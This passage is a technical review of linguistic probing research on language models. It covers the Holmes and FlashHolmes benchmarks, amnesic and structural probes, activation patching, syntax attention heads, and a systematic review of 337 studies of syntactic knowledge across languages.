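Waldis and colleagues took most of the material for Holmes from existing resources, including BLiMP. The original BLiMP test compares the probabilities a model assigns to acceptable and unacceptable sentences, whereas Holmes uses a classifier to distinguish them based on the model's hidden states. All the datasets are in English.

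For each dataset, Holmes trains a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden states, averaging them over several words when the label applies to a phrase or sentence. It repeats this with five random seeds. The score is usually macro F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

The results barely depend on the seed, with an average standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Average selectivity is 0.31, but Waldis and colleagues calculated it only for models with up to 200 million parameters, to save computing time. This leaves larger models unchecked, although their longer hidden states give a linear classifier more capacity to memorise. The biggest Llama 2 has 8,192 numbers per token, so the classifier has more than ten times as many weights to train as it does on BERT.

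Holmes ranks models by their mean winning rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. A model that beat 29 of the 58 other models on every dataset would have a rate of 50%. Beating another model narrowly counts as much as beating it by 20 points, and adding weak models raises the rates of stronger ones. The winning rate does not show how well any model handles a linguistic phenomenon.

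### Size, architecture and instruction tuning

FLAN-UL2, an instruction-tuned model with 20 billion parameters, came first overall, but no model was best at everything. The classifiers generally scored higher on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. Comparing scores across these areas is risky because Holmes' datasets differ in size and number of labels. Average scores ranged from about 0.3 on many-label tasks to between 0.6 and 0.9 on easy two-way choices. Rocchetti and Ferrara nevertheless repeat the difference between areas in their review as a finding about what models are good at.

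Comparisons between models on the same datasets are safer. Larger models did better, with winning rates rising from about 20% to 60% in the Pythia family and from about 40% to 70% in the T5 family. Scores for morphology and syntax improved suddenly at around half a billion parameters in Pythia and one billion in T5, while scores in the other areas improved more gradually.

Architecture mattered even more than Waldis and colleagues had expected. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five masked models like BERT had an average winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for six left-to-right models. On the most common words, classifiers labelled parts of speech more reliably using representations from BERT, which has 110 million parameters, than from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion.

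Waldis and colleagues conclude that left-to-right models have less linguistic competence, but part of the gap arises because the classifier uses only the hidden state of the word it is labeling. "Light" is a noun in "The light faded" and an adjective in "The light bag". A left-to-right model computes the hidden state of "light" before it processes the next word, so the two hidden states are identical and no classifier could label both correctly. The model may well distinguish the two uses one word later. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so its hidden state for "light" can reflect the word that follows.

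Using only the last layer may also hide information, as Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. In the Gaussian experiments on anomalous sentences, for example, accuracy fell sharply at the last layer. The result is still useful to anyone building a part-of-speech tagger on a model's last layer, but it is much weaker evidence that BERT encodes more about English than Llama 2 does.

Of eleven instruction-tuned models, six had a higher overall winning rate than their base models, and five had a lower one. The table gives the change in percentage points for four of them.

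| Tuned model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Reasoning | Discourse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, 7B | −8 | +5 | −6 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| Tülu-2, 70B | +14 | 0 | −9 | −4 | +1 | −2 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70B | +24 | +13 | +3 | +3 | +13 | +10 |
| FLAN-UL2, 20B | +41 | +15 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +12 |

On average, morphology gained the most, about 10 points, followed by syntax with 5. Semantics lost 3 points. Waldis and colleagues infer that tuning makes models better at imitating language than at understanding it. The averages fit this only loosely, because reasoning, which they count as part of understanding, also gained about 4 points. Results varied so much between models that the choice of tuning data probably matters more than tuning itself. Vicuna and Tülu-2 were both tuned from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Vicuna, which used a relatively small set of high-quality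 instructions, gained 7 points overall, while Tülu-2, which used more instructions of lower quality, lost 4.

### Agreement with prompting-based benchmarks

Waldis and colleagues compared their ranking with that of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored open models on tasks such as school mathematics and general knowledge. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

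For Holmes' reasoning datasets, τ was 0.775, so the two rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs. For morphology, τ was 0.653, and for the other three areas it was between 0.547 and 0.580. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so the rankings would partly agree even if the benchmarks measured different abilities.

The second comparison used the BLiMP tasks that Holmes shares with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). When the models were prompted with HELM's instructions, τ was only 0.05, which means the two rankings agreed on little more than half of the pairs of models, about as many as two random orders would. Waldis and colleagues take this as a sign that only probing can isolate linguistic knowledge. However, most of the prompted scores were below chance, so the prompted ranking probably reflected how the models handled the instructions, and a good measure of grammar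 would not have matched it. Comparing probing with sentence probabilities, which need neither a prompt nor a classifier, would have been a better test. Waldis and colleagues call for a fuller comparison of the three methods.

### A ranking and a profile

The project's website, *A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, presents the results in a leaderboard that ranks the models and an "Explorer" that breaks the scores down by area, phenomenon and dataset. Both use the same experiments, so test material is not what distinguishes linguistic probing from leaderboards.

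The ranking is mainly useful for choosing a model whose hidden states will be input to another program, such as a tagger. It is a poor guide for choosing a model to write letters or answer questions, since small masked models do well on it and can't do either job properly. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) gives another reason for caution, since it found that syntax probing results do not explain how well models do on targeted grammar tests.

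A model's profile across categories is more informative than its overall score. In the tuning table, the smaller Llama-2-Chat and Tülu-2 both lost 2 points overall, but one lost 8 points on morphology and the other gained 14. The overall score would therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know what tuning does to a model. The researcher also needs the dataset scores, because the winning rates in the profile can fall simply when other models are better.

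Testing a 70-billion-parameter model on Holmes takes about six days on a graphics processor to compute the hidden states and another two to train the classifiers. FlashHolmes, a reduced version, needs about 3% of that computation because it leaves out 18 datasets with restrictive licences and keeps only 1/32 of the training examples. Waldis and colleagues chose that fraction by checking how much it changed the ranking of models. With 95% confidence, a model's rank shifts by no more than about one and a half places.

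This is the right check for a leaderboard, but the ranking could stay stable while scores for individual phenomena changed. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training data made part-of-speech probes more selective but substantially lowered accuracy at predicting which word each word depends on. Tang and Qu's filtered BLiMP kept the ranking but lost many revealing items.

### Later uses of FlashHolmes

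Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, built a small masked model that keeps information about a word's position separate from information about its meaning. They report that this separation improved results on 42 of 65 FlashHolmes phenomena. The model had no advantage on GLUE, where it averaged 0.78 and two of the three comparison models averaged 0.79. Its hidden states are slightly longer than those of the comparison models (768 numbers against 720), which may explain some of the gain on FlashHolmes.

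Lequeu and colleagues use the count of 42 to recommend a design, much as developers use a leaderboard score. Li considers this kind of use less important in probing. Still, most of Lequeu and colleagues' study is about how the model handles position, and FlashHolmes detected a difference that GLUE had missed.

Oota and colleagues used FlashHolmes to test what language models lose when compressed. They compressed Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, either by storing the weights less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones. They also measured how well each model's hidden states still predicted the brain activity of nine people listening to stories. Compression hurt performance on discourse, syntax and morphology the most, while most compression methods barely affected the brain predictions.

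This use of FlashHolmes closely fits Li's description of probing, and it needs no ranking because it compares each compressed model with the original. A developer who shrinks a model to run on a phone could make the same comparison before release. For chat models whose hidden states are private, only the companies that own them could run the test.

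## Whether models use the syntax that probes find

Suppose a developer compresses a model and its syntax scores on FlashHolmes fall. The lower scores are a reason to expect worse sentences only if the model uses the information that the classifiers find in its hidden states. If it doesn't, the classifiers could show strengths or weaknesses that make no difference to users.

### Information a model does not need

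In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models' sentence vectors contain information that is useless for the task the models were trained on. From MNLI, the inference dataset behind HANS, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training pairs. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a model tell entailment from contradiction. They trained several small networks on these pairs and, separately, the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs. They then used a classifier to predict, from a network's vector for a new sentence, whether the main verb was in the present or past tense.

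The difference in training hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. For one network, accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar when the classifier predicted whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same network with random vectors and trained it on MNLI, accuracy on tense was 61%, compared with 82% for pre-trained vectors. The networks were also simpler than BERT, which was trained to predict words, a task for which tense is useful. The experiment therefore shows that a model can contain information its task doesn't require, but not how often language models do.

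### Deleting information from BERT

A more direct test is to delete the information from the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on from every hidden state.
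3. Repeat with new classifiers until they do no better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

Deleting anything from a hidden state may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

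| Property | Classifier accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place…) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
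| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. Phrase boundaries were also easy to recover, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, the classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (0.085).

Two of these results need qualifying. Removing 738 directions leaves very little of BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states. Removing that many random directions also ruined BERT's predictions, so the drop for dependency links is weak evidence that BERT uses them. The phrase-boundary result also depends on the words being visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random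 directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a hidden word. It may also use them in earlier layers but not in the last.

### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole parse trees rather than single-word labels such as part of speech. They used dependency trees, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is linked directly to "was" because the chef was out of food. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree (store – to – went – chef – was).

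The structural probe tests whether distances between hidden states match these numbers of links. Hidden states also contain a lot besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B, which keeps some directions and suppresses others:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training on thousands of sentences with known trees adjusts B until d is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree.

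An invented example shows how squared distances can match a tree exactly. Suppose multiplying by B gives these positions:

| Word | Position | Squared distance from "was" | Links from "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| went | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

Each link changes one new coordinate by 1, so it adds exactly 1 to the squared distance.

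A program turns the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, known as the minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of the correct tree's links that this tree contains. A seven-word sentence has six links, so a probe that finds four of them scores 4/6, or 0.67. The score ignores which of two linked words depends on the other.

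Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for ELMo and BERT, but not for baselines such as word vectors that ignore context. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, Hewitt warns that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". The post also gives a few example sentences in which the subject and verb stay close together in BERT's hidden states, even with several other nouns between them. Hewitt thought this might be connected with BERT's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, but left a proper study to others.

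### Parse trees and BLiMP scores in 32 models

Ananth Agarwal, Jasper Jian, Christopher Manning and Shikhar Murty did such a study in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They reasoned that if probes reveal a model's knowledge of syntax, the models whose probes recover the most accurate trees should do best on BLiMP's minimal pairs. They tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three probes: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and stretch the hidden states, and the head-word probe. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of the links.

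A model with generally good hidden states might do well on both the syntax-tree probe and BLiMP, even if the trees contributed nothing to its BLiMP score. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a non-syntactic control probe, which predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead test whether a classifier can memorise random labels.

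They trained the probes on the Penn Treebank, chose the layer with the best trees for each model, and applied the probes to BLiMP's acceptable sentences. Then they fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × tree score + error

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a model that recovered 10 points more of the links would be expected to score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value was 0.117, so if there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The adjusted R² was 0.049, so tree scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. The variant gave nearly the same result, and the head-word probe had a slope of zero.

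Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy does not predict performance on BLiMP at all, which is slightly too strong a claim to make from 32 models. The slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship is still possible. But a relationship this weak would be of little use for predicting a model's BLiMP performance from its probing accuracy.

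Only one of the 13 phenomena that Agarwal and colleagues count in BLiMP, anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves / herself"), had a statistically significant relationship with a syntactic probe. For the structural probe, the slope was 0.165, with p = 0.019 and an adjusted R² of 0.268. However, the control probe, which tests for word similarity, had a similarly strong relationship with irregular forms ("Aaron broke / broken the unicycle"), with a slope of 0.287, p = 0.009 and an adjusted R² of 0.299. Word similarity should be unrelated to verb forms, so Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the anaphor result is also spurious.

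The control probe contains no syntax, yet it predicted scores on a grammar test. This may not be pure chance, because people and models have to learn irregular forms word by word, and the control probe measures how much information the hidden states keep about individual words. Either way, a similar correlation for a syntactic probe is weak evidence that the model relies on syntax.

### The link between a subject and its verb

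Many links in a whole tree don't matter for a given BLiMP pair, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the one link that should matter most. To choose between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the version with "aggravates", a model has to connect the verb with "prints" rather than "vase". They checked whether the structural probe recovered this link and whether the model passed the pair. They did this for four of BLiMP's hardest paradigms, two on agreement and two on question words and gaps.

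In three of the four, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. Unrelated results would agree about as often. For example, if the probe recovers 70% of the links and the model passes 60% of the pairs, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of pairs by chance.

This is to be expected in a left-to-right model. The probe compares the hidden states of "prints" and "aggravate", but the model predicts "aggravate" from the hidden state of the word before it, "vase". It computes the hidden state of "aggravate" only once the verb is in its input, so the link that the probe measures can affect only the probabilities of later words, such as "Nina". For the 21 of the 32 models that work from left to right, a better test of whether they use the syntax would look for information about the subject in the hidden state of "vase", where the model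 predicts the verb.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared a model's answers with what a probe can recover on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", the understood subject of "leave" is Mary, the object of "told", so linguists call this object control. In "John promised Mary to leave", the understood subject is John, the subject of "promised", so this is subject control. A model that always picks the nearest noun would answer "Mary" both times, so only the second sentence tests whether a model does more than that.

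The test has 48 items, with eight of each type in English, Chinese and German. Lu and colleagues ran it on seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families. They took three measurements on every item, each a choice between the same two people:

- **Behaviour:** the probabilities the model gives to the two names after a question such as "Who is understood to leave early?", or to two paraphrases of the sentence.
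- **Readout:** the scores of the two names when the model's own final calculation, which normally turns the last layer into word probabilities, is applied to an earlier layer.
- **Probe:** the choice made by a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of the other 47 items.

In every model, the probe's average score over all items was at least as high as the readout's, which was at least as high as the behavioural score. The largest gap was for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on subject control. When asked the question, it preferred the right name on only 6 of the 24 items (0.250), while the probe scored 0.903 and the readout 0.667. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 0.583 on subject control when choosing a paraphrase, while the probe scored 1.000.

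Lu and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain the information but that it gets lost before the output. This is the most interesting thing a probe could reveal, because a developer would learn that the model has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it. But each of the two examples has a problem.

### Unfamiliar verbs and swapped options

The smaller model's probe probably learned part of the task from its training labels. All eight German subject-control items use the verb *versprach* ("promised"), and half of the English ones use "promised". A classifier could therefore learn from the other items that this verb goes with the first name, even if the hidden states don't group it with other subject-control verbs. To rule this out, Lu and colleagues trained the classifier without any items containing a given verb, then tested it on that verb.

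For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe's score on subject control fell from 0.903 to 0.472, about the same as guessing. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, it fell from 0.917 to 0.250. Scores on object control held up in every model. This pattern would result if the classifiers treated every unfamiliar verb like "told". Only Qwen3-14B Instruct passed, with a drop from 0.986 to 0.972. Its hidden states must contain something that subject-control verbs have in common, since the classifier recognised verbs missing from its training data, even across languages.

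Most of the larger model's apparent failure to use the information seems to have come from the order of the options in the behavioural test. Lu and colleagues also ran two versions of the test that averaged over both orders to cancel any preference for a position, and in these Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 0.938 and 0.958 on subject control.

| Model | Behaviour, largest gap | Behaviour, both orders averaged | Probe | Probe, unfamiliar verbs |
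|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.250 | 0.500 and 0.646 | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.583 | 0.938 and 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.972 |

After both checks, neither model is a clear case of having the information but failing to use it. The small model does badly, but there is no good evidence that it represents subject control in general. The large model does represent it, and answers correctly once its preference for a position cancels out. A smaller gap remains when the large model has to name the person. It then gets 19 of the 24 subject-control items right (0.792), and five mistakes are too few to support a general claim.

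The probe scores also have a built-in advantage, because Lu and colleagues report the best result over all layers and over five ways of combining the hidden states of different words. For Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, that is the best of 200 classifiers. If 200 classifiers guessed independently on 48 items, the best would typically get about 70% right. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real advantage is smaller, and it cannot explain scores of 90% or more. It could easily explain why the probe scored 0.604 on the base version of Gemma 4 when behaviour scored 0.562, a difference of two items. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) calls it "opportunistic" to report only a model's best layer. In its example, two related effects peaked at different layers in all 13 models.

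### Comparing models and comparing measurements

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* mainly compares models with each other, while *Encoded but Not Decoded* compares several measurements of the same model on the same items, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose three models recover 70%, 80% and 90% of the links in parse trees, and all three pass 85% of BLiMP pairs. A regression would find no relationship, but each model might still depend on its trees if 70% of the links is enough for BLiMP.

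Comparing measurements on the same items avoids this problem, because differences between models no longer matter. But when the probe's result and the model's answer differ, this shows only that the information did not determine that answer. The same model might still use the information when it continues a story about John and Mary, and testing that requires an experiment like the one on BERT.

### Replacing hidden states

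In activation patching, researchers run a model on one sentence, save a hidden state and insert it at the same place while the model processes another sentence. If the answer to the second sentence changes in the expected way, the hidden state carried information that affects the output. Lu and colleagues did this with four of their models. At each layer, they inserted states from sentences the model had got right and from sentences it had got wrong, and compared how often each kind corrected a wrong answer.

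On subject control, patching in the two base models worked best at or near the probe's best layer. In the two instruction-tuned models, it worked best about ten layers after the probe's best layer. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe did best at layer 16, while patching had its largest effect at layer 26, where states from correctly answered sentences corrected 37 percentage points more answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers.

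They also tried steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states instead of replacing them. They steered Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the probe's direction, towards the right answer, and none of its 18 wrong answers on subject control changed. They infer that the direction the probe found does not affect the output. However, this model's probe had failed on unfamiliar verbs, so the direction may have had little to do with control. The result therefore does not show whether the model uses information about control.

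The patching results are also uneven. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, layer 27 had the largest positive effect on subject control (0.19) but a large negative effect on object control (−0.42), where states from correctly answered sentences did worse than states from the other sentences. There were 24 items of each type, so these results are best treated as suggestions to test in a larger experiment.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that patching can also mislead, because an inserted state may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. According to the survey, a claim to have found a mechanism for subject-verb agreement requires evidence that the component is necessary, that the result holds for new words and sentence structures, and that word frequency does not explain it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of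 Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* notes that causal methods that involve training can overfit, just like probing classifiers.

### Redirecting attention to the wrong noun

Some parts of a model appear to track syntax, but that doesn't show that the model uses them for syntax. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which control how much information a word's hidden state takes from each earlier word. Earlier research had found four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that consistently connect verbs with their subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-2 relies on these heads.

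They used 48 sentences such as "The woman by the window is…", with one continuation that suits the subject ("amused") and one that suits the other noun ("dusty"). P is the probability of "amused" when only these two words are possible. They compared it with two short sentences that leave no doubt about the subject:

σ = (P − P_window) / (P_woman − P_window)

P_woman comes from "The woman is…" and P_window from "The window is…". If these are 0.90 and 0.10, and the full sentence gives 0.85, then σ = 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.94. σ is 1 when the model treats "woman" as the subject and 0 when it treats "window" as the subject.

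GPT-2's average was indeed 0.94. Timkey and Linzen then made all four heads attend only to "window" or its equivalent when the model processed the verb. If GPT-2 depended on these heads to find the subject, σ should have fallen below 0.5. It fell only to 0.72, so the model still usually preferred the word that suited the true subject.

They also compared the four heads with random sets of four others. The subject-verb heads had a significantly larger effect when they measured the probabilities of all possible next words, but not when they measured only the two continuations. The heads therefore seem to have some influence, but GPT-2 must have other ways to find the subject. When an experiment removes or alters information that is also available elsewhere in the model, a small effect does not show that the model has no use for it.

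### A hidden sense of grammaticality

Li and Kim's direction separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences raises the same problem. Their evidence that such information exists is strong. In one control, they probed the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes should fail there because nothing is ungrammatical yet, and they did. Probes trained on single BLiMP paradigms did at most 1.65 percentage points better at that word than probes trained on shuffled labels.

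Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found similar information without training the probe on a linguist's examples. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. For example, "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible". A linear classifier learned to separate the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden states of six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

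The classifier then did better than sentence probability on BLiMP and two other English tests of grammaticality, although the errors in these tests are much subtler than those in its training data. It also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 (9B), a classifier trained only on English had an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish and 0.70 in Japanese, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for sentence probability (0.5 is chance). Sentence probability was slightly better for matched pairs of Dutch sentences.

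When both sentences in a pair were grammatical and only one was plausible, the classifier did worse than sentence probability. It had therefore learned something closer to grammar than to what usually happens in the world. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probabilities, from 0.09 to 0.47 across models and tests.

Wang and colleagues take the low correlation as evidence that models represent grammaticality separately from likelihood. The correlation does not show whether models use grammaticality when assigning probabilities, because a sentence's probability depends so much on its message and length that the correlation would probably be low even if they always used it.

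An experiment that removed the information would be more informative but difficult. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier worked reasonably well with only about ten well-chosen numbers from the hidden states, and that randomly chosen numbers also worked to some extent. The information is apparently spread widely through the model, so deleting it in one place may change little, as Hardy and Padó suspected after their own attempt.

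### What counts as a weakness

A behavioural probe gives the most direct evidence of a weakness. If a model keeps choosing the wrong person as the one who will leave in "John promised Mary to leave", even after researchers have swapped the options and tried other wordings, its users should expect mistakes with such sentences, whatever its hidden states contain. Qwen3-14B Instruct's score of 0.583 does not show a weakness in grammar, because it rose above 0.9 when the order of the options no longer mattered. The model preferred options in a particular position, and fixing that preference does not involve grammar.

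A low score on a representational probe shows that one kind of classifier could not find the information in one layer. The model may still get the syntax right, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that the classifier cannot detect. Representational probes also seem poor at showing which parts of grammar are hard for models. In the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues analysed, researchers found syntactic information about equally often across different kinds of phenomena, whereas BLiMP scores vary widely between, for example, agreement and islands.

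If a model fails in its behaviour but a probe succeeds on the same items, the model may have the knowledge and not apply it. Researchers should test the probe on new words before drawing that conclusion, as Lu and colleagues did with verbs. If the model does have the knowledge, a better prompt or a little extra training may be enough to fix the failure. BERT may have had this problem on HANS, since it did far better after such training.

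Researchers can say that a model depends on some information only if removing or changing it affects the output more than a comparable random change does. By this test, BERT depends on parts of speech. If the effect is no larger than that of a random change, the result is harder to interpret, as with GPT-2's attention heads, because the model may have the same information in more than one place.

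Li counts both kinds of probe as ways of showing where a model is weak. Representational probes can do this only when combined with a check of the model's behaviour. The developer whose compressed model scored lower on FlashHolmes should test both versions on minimal pairs and on the kind of text the model will have to write. If the compressed model does just as well, the lower score matters mainly to people who want to use its hidden states for something other than generating text.

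## A review of 337 studies: where models are weak across grammar and languages

Li claims that linguistic probing gives a global view of where models are weak, but few studies cover enough of grammar to do this alone, so a global view has to come from combining them. Of the 337 articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 62% tested only one kind of syntactic phenomenon, and another 24% tested two. Six earlier reviews had summarised parts of this literature in prose. Graichen and colleagues put the results in a database, so readers can check whether the combined results give the global view that Li claims.

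### Finding and coding the studies

A systematic review follows published rules for finding, selecting and coding studies. The method is common in medicine but rare in research on language models. Graichen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles on the syntactic knowledge of language models, followed the references in the six earlier reviews, and checked the articles citing those reviews. This gave them 636 candidates. They kept the ones that tested Transformer language models for syntax and had appeared by 31 July 2025. They left out surveys, blog posts and studies of older networks such as LSTMs. They also left out theses, so Li's would not have qualified. The remaining 337 articles contain 3,074 separate results.

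The review records 32 variables for each article, such as the models, languages and methods, and sorts the linguistic phenomena into 11 categories based on the articles' own terms. Two AI tools, NotebookLM and ChatGPT, helped fill in four of the variables. The researchers checked every entry by hand for two of these four, and checked 50 articles for the other two, finding accuracies of 97% and 93%.

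They saw no need for several people to code the same article because they considered the work to be copying down stated facts. That is true of recording a model's name, but less convincing for deciding which category a phenomenon belongs to or whether a study's evidence for syntactic knowledge was clear or mixed.

### English grammar by category

The most comparable results are for BLiMP, the set of English minimal pairs. The database has BLiMP scores from 25 papers, but only 11 gave scores by category. The other 14 gave only averages, which by Madsen and colleagues' criterion measure performance without explaining anything. So researchers often used BLiMP as an ordinary benchmark rather than as a probe.

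The 11 papers supply 368 scores because most tested several models. The table compares the median scores with those of individual crowdworkers in the original BLiMP study.

| BLiMP categories | Models, median for each category | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor, determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement | above 85% | 91–98% |
| Binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers, islands | below 75% | 84–90% |

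Graichen and colleagues conclude that models are better at formal syntax than at the syntax-semantics interface. Part of the difference probably comes from harder or less clear items, because people also averaged about 7 points lower on the interface items. But the models' medians differ by more than 10 points, so the items are unlikely to explain all of it.

Ellipsis does not fit the pattern, because several models match or beat people in this category even though form and meaning interact. To understand "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few", a reader has to work out that Stacey cleans books. Graichen and colleagues suspect that models do well because BLiMP covers only certain cases of missing nouns, with errors that may be easy to spot. The unacceptable version of the sentence ends in "a few important", which a model can reject because the adjective has no noun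 after it, without working out what Stacey cleans.

Models that did well in one category usually did well in the others. Graichen and colleagues ranked the models in each category, and the rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.58. This means that, on average, two categories put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order. The rankings for argument structure and control were the most similar (0.82), while the ranking for quantifiers agreed only weakly to moderately with the rest.

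Because the rankings are consistent, someone who only wants to know which model is best at English grammar loses little by looking at the overall score. That score does not show that even good models tend to do worse on binding than on agreement. The consistent rankings also slightly weaken the case for probing, because two models with the same average but opposite weaknesses are probably uncommon. However, the models in the database range from tiny to large, and consistent rankings are easy to get when models differ that much. Most buyers choose among models of similar strength, whose rankings may be much less consistent.

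### Scores in 113 languages

Graichen and colleagues also combined more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 studies, covering 113 languages. Comparing averages would mean little because the studies used different sentences and methods, so the researchers fitted a regression. It estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, and allows for differences between individual models and studies.

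One factor was digital support, a five-level classification of languages by the data and software available for them. Each level added about 6.5 points of accuracy, so models should score about 26 points higher on the same phenomenon in a language four levels above another.

The regression also estimated how far each phenomenon lies from the average:

| Phenomenon | Effect on accuracy (points) | Statistically significant |
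|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and other word properties | +12 | yes |
| Agreement | +11 | yes |
| Binding and coreference | +3 | no |
| Ellipsis and filler-gap | 0 | no |
| Dependency parsing | −4 | no |
| Hierarchical structure, such as centre embedding | −6 | yes |
| Argument structure and constructions | −9 | yes |
| Negation and negative polarity items | −9 | yes |

This only partly supports the English pattern, because binding involves meaning but is not below average here, and hierarchical structure is about form but is below average.

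The result for languages also has a narrow basis, even though the database covers 113 of them. The study that introduced MultiBLiMP supplied 77% of the scores for agreement. MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages, so for many of them the database probably has little except agreement. Some of the gap may also come from the tests, since Chen and Jumelet raised scores in low-resource languages just by adding a little context.

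### Why the map comes from behaviour

Almost all the evidence for these strengths and weaknesses comes from behavioural probes. The 147 probing studies had a success rate of 85% and found syntactic information about equally often for every kind of phenomenon. Of another 140 articles that examined models' internal mechanisms, 79% found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, again without marked differences between phenomena.

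The coding may hide some differences, because Graichen and colleagues recorded only whether a study succeeded, failed or had mixed results. A classifier that scored 75% and one that scored 97% could both count as successes. Journals and conferences are also more likely to publish positive findings, which would raise the success rate for every phenomenon. Even with finer coding, a list of what classifiers can recover would not show where a model's output goes wrong.

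Most of the articles on internal mechanisms study models after training, as Li describes, and look at whole layers or larger parts. The review calls this work "post-hoc" and "global". It uses "global" for the size of the part under study, so an article can examine an entire layer without giving the kind of overview that Li means.

### What the database leaves out

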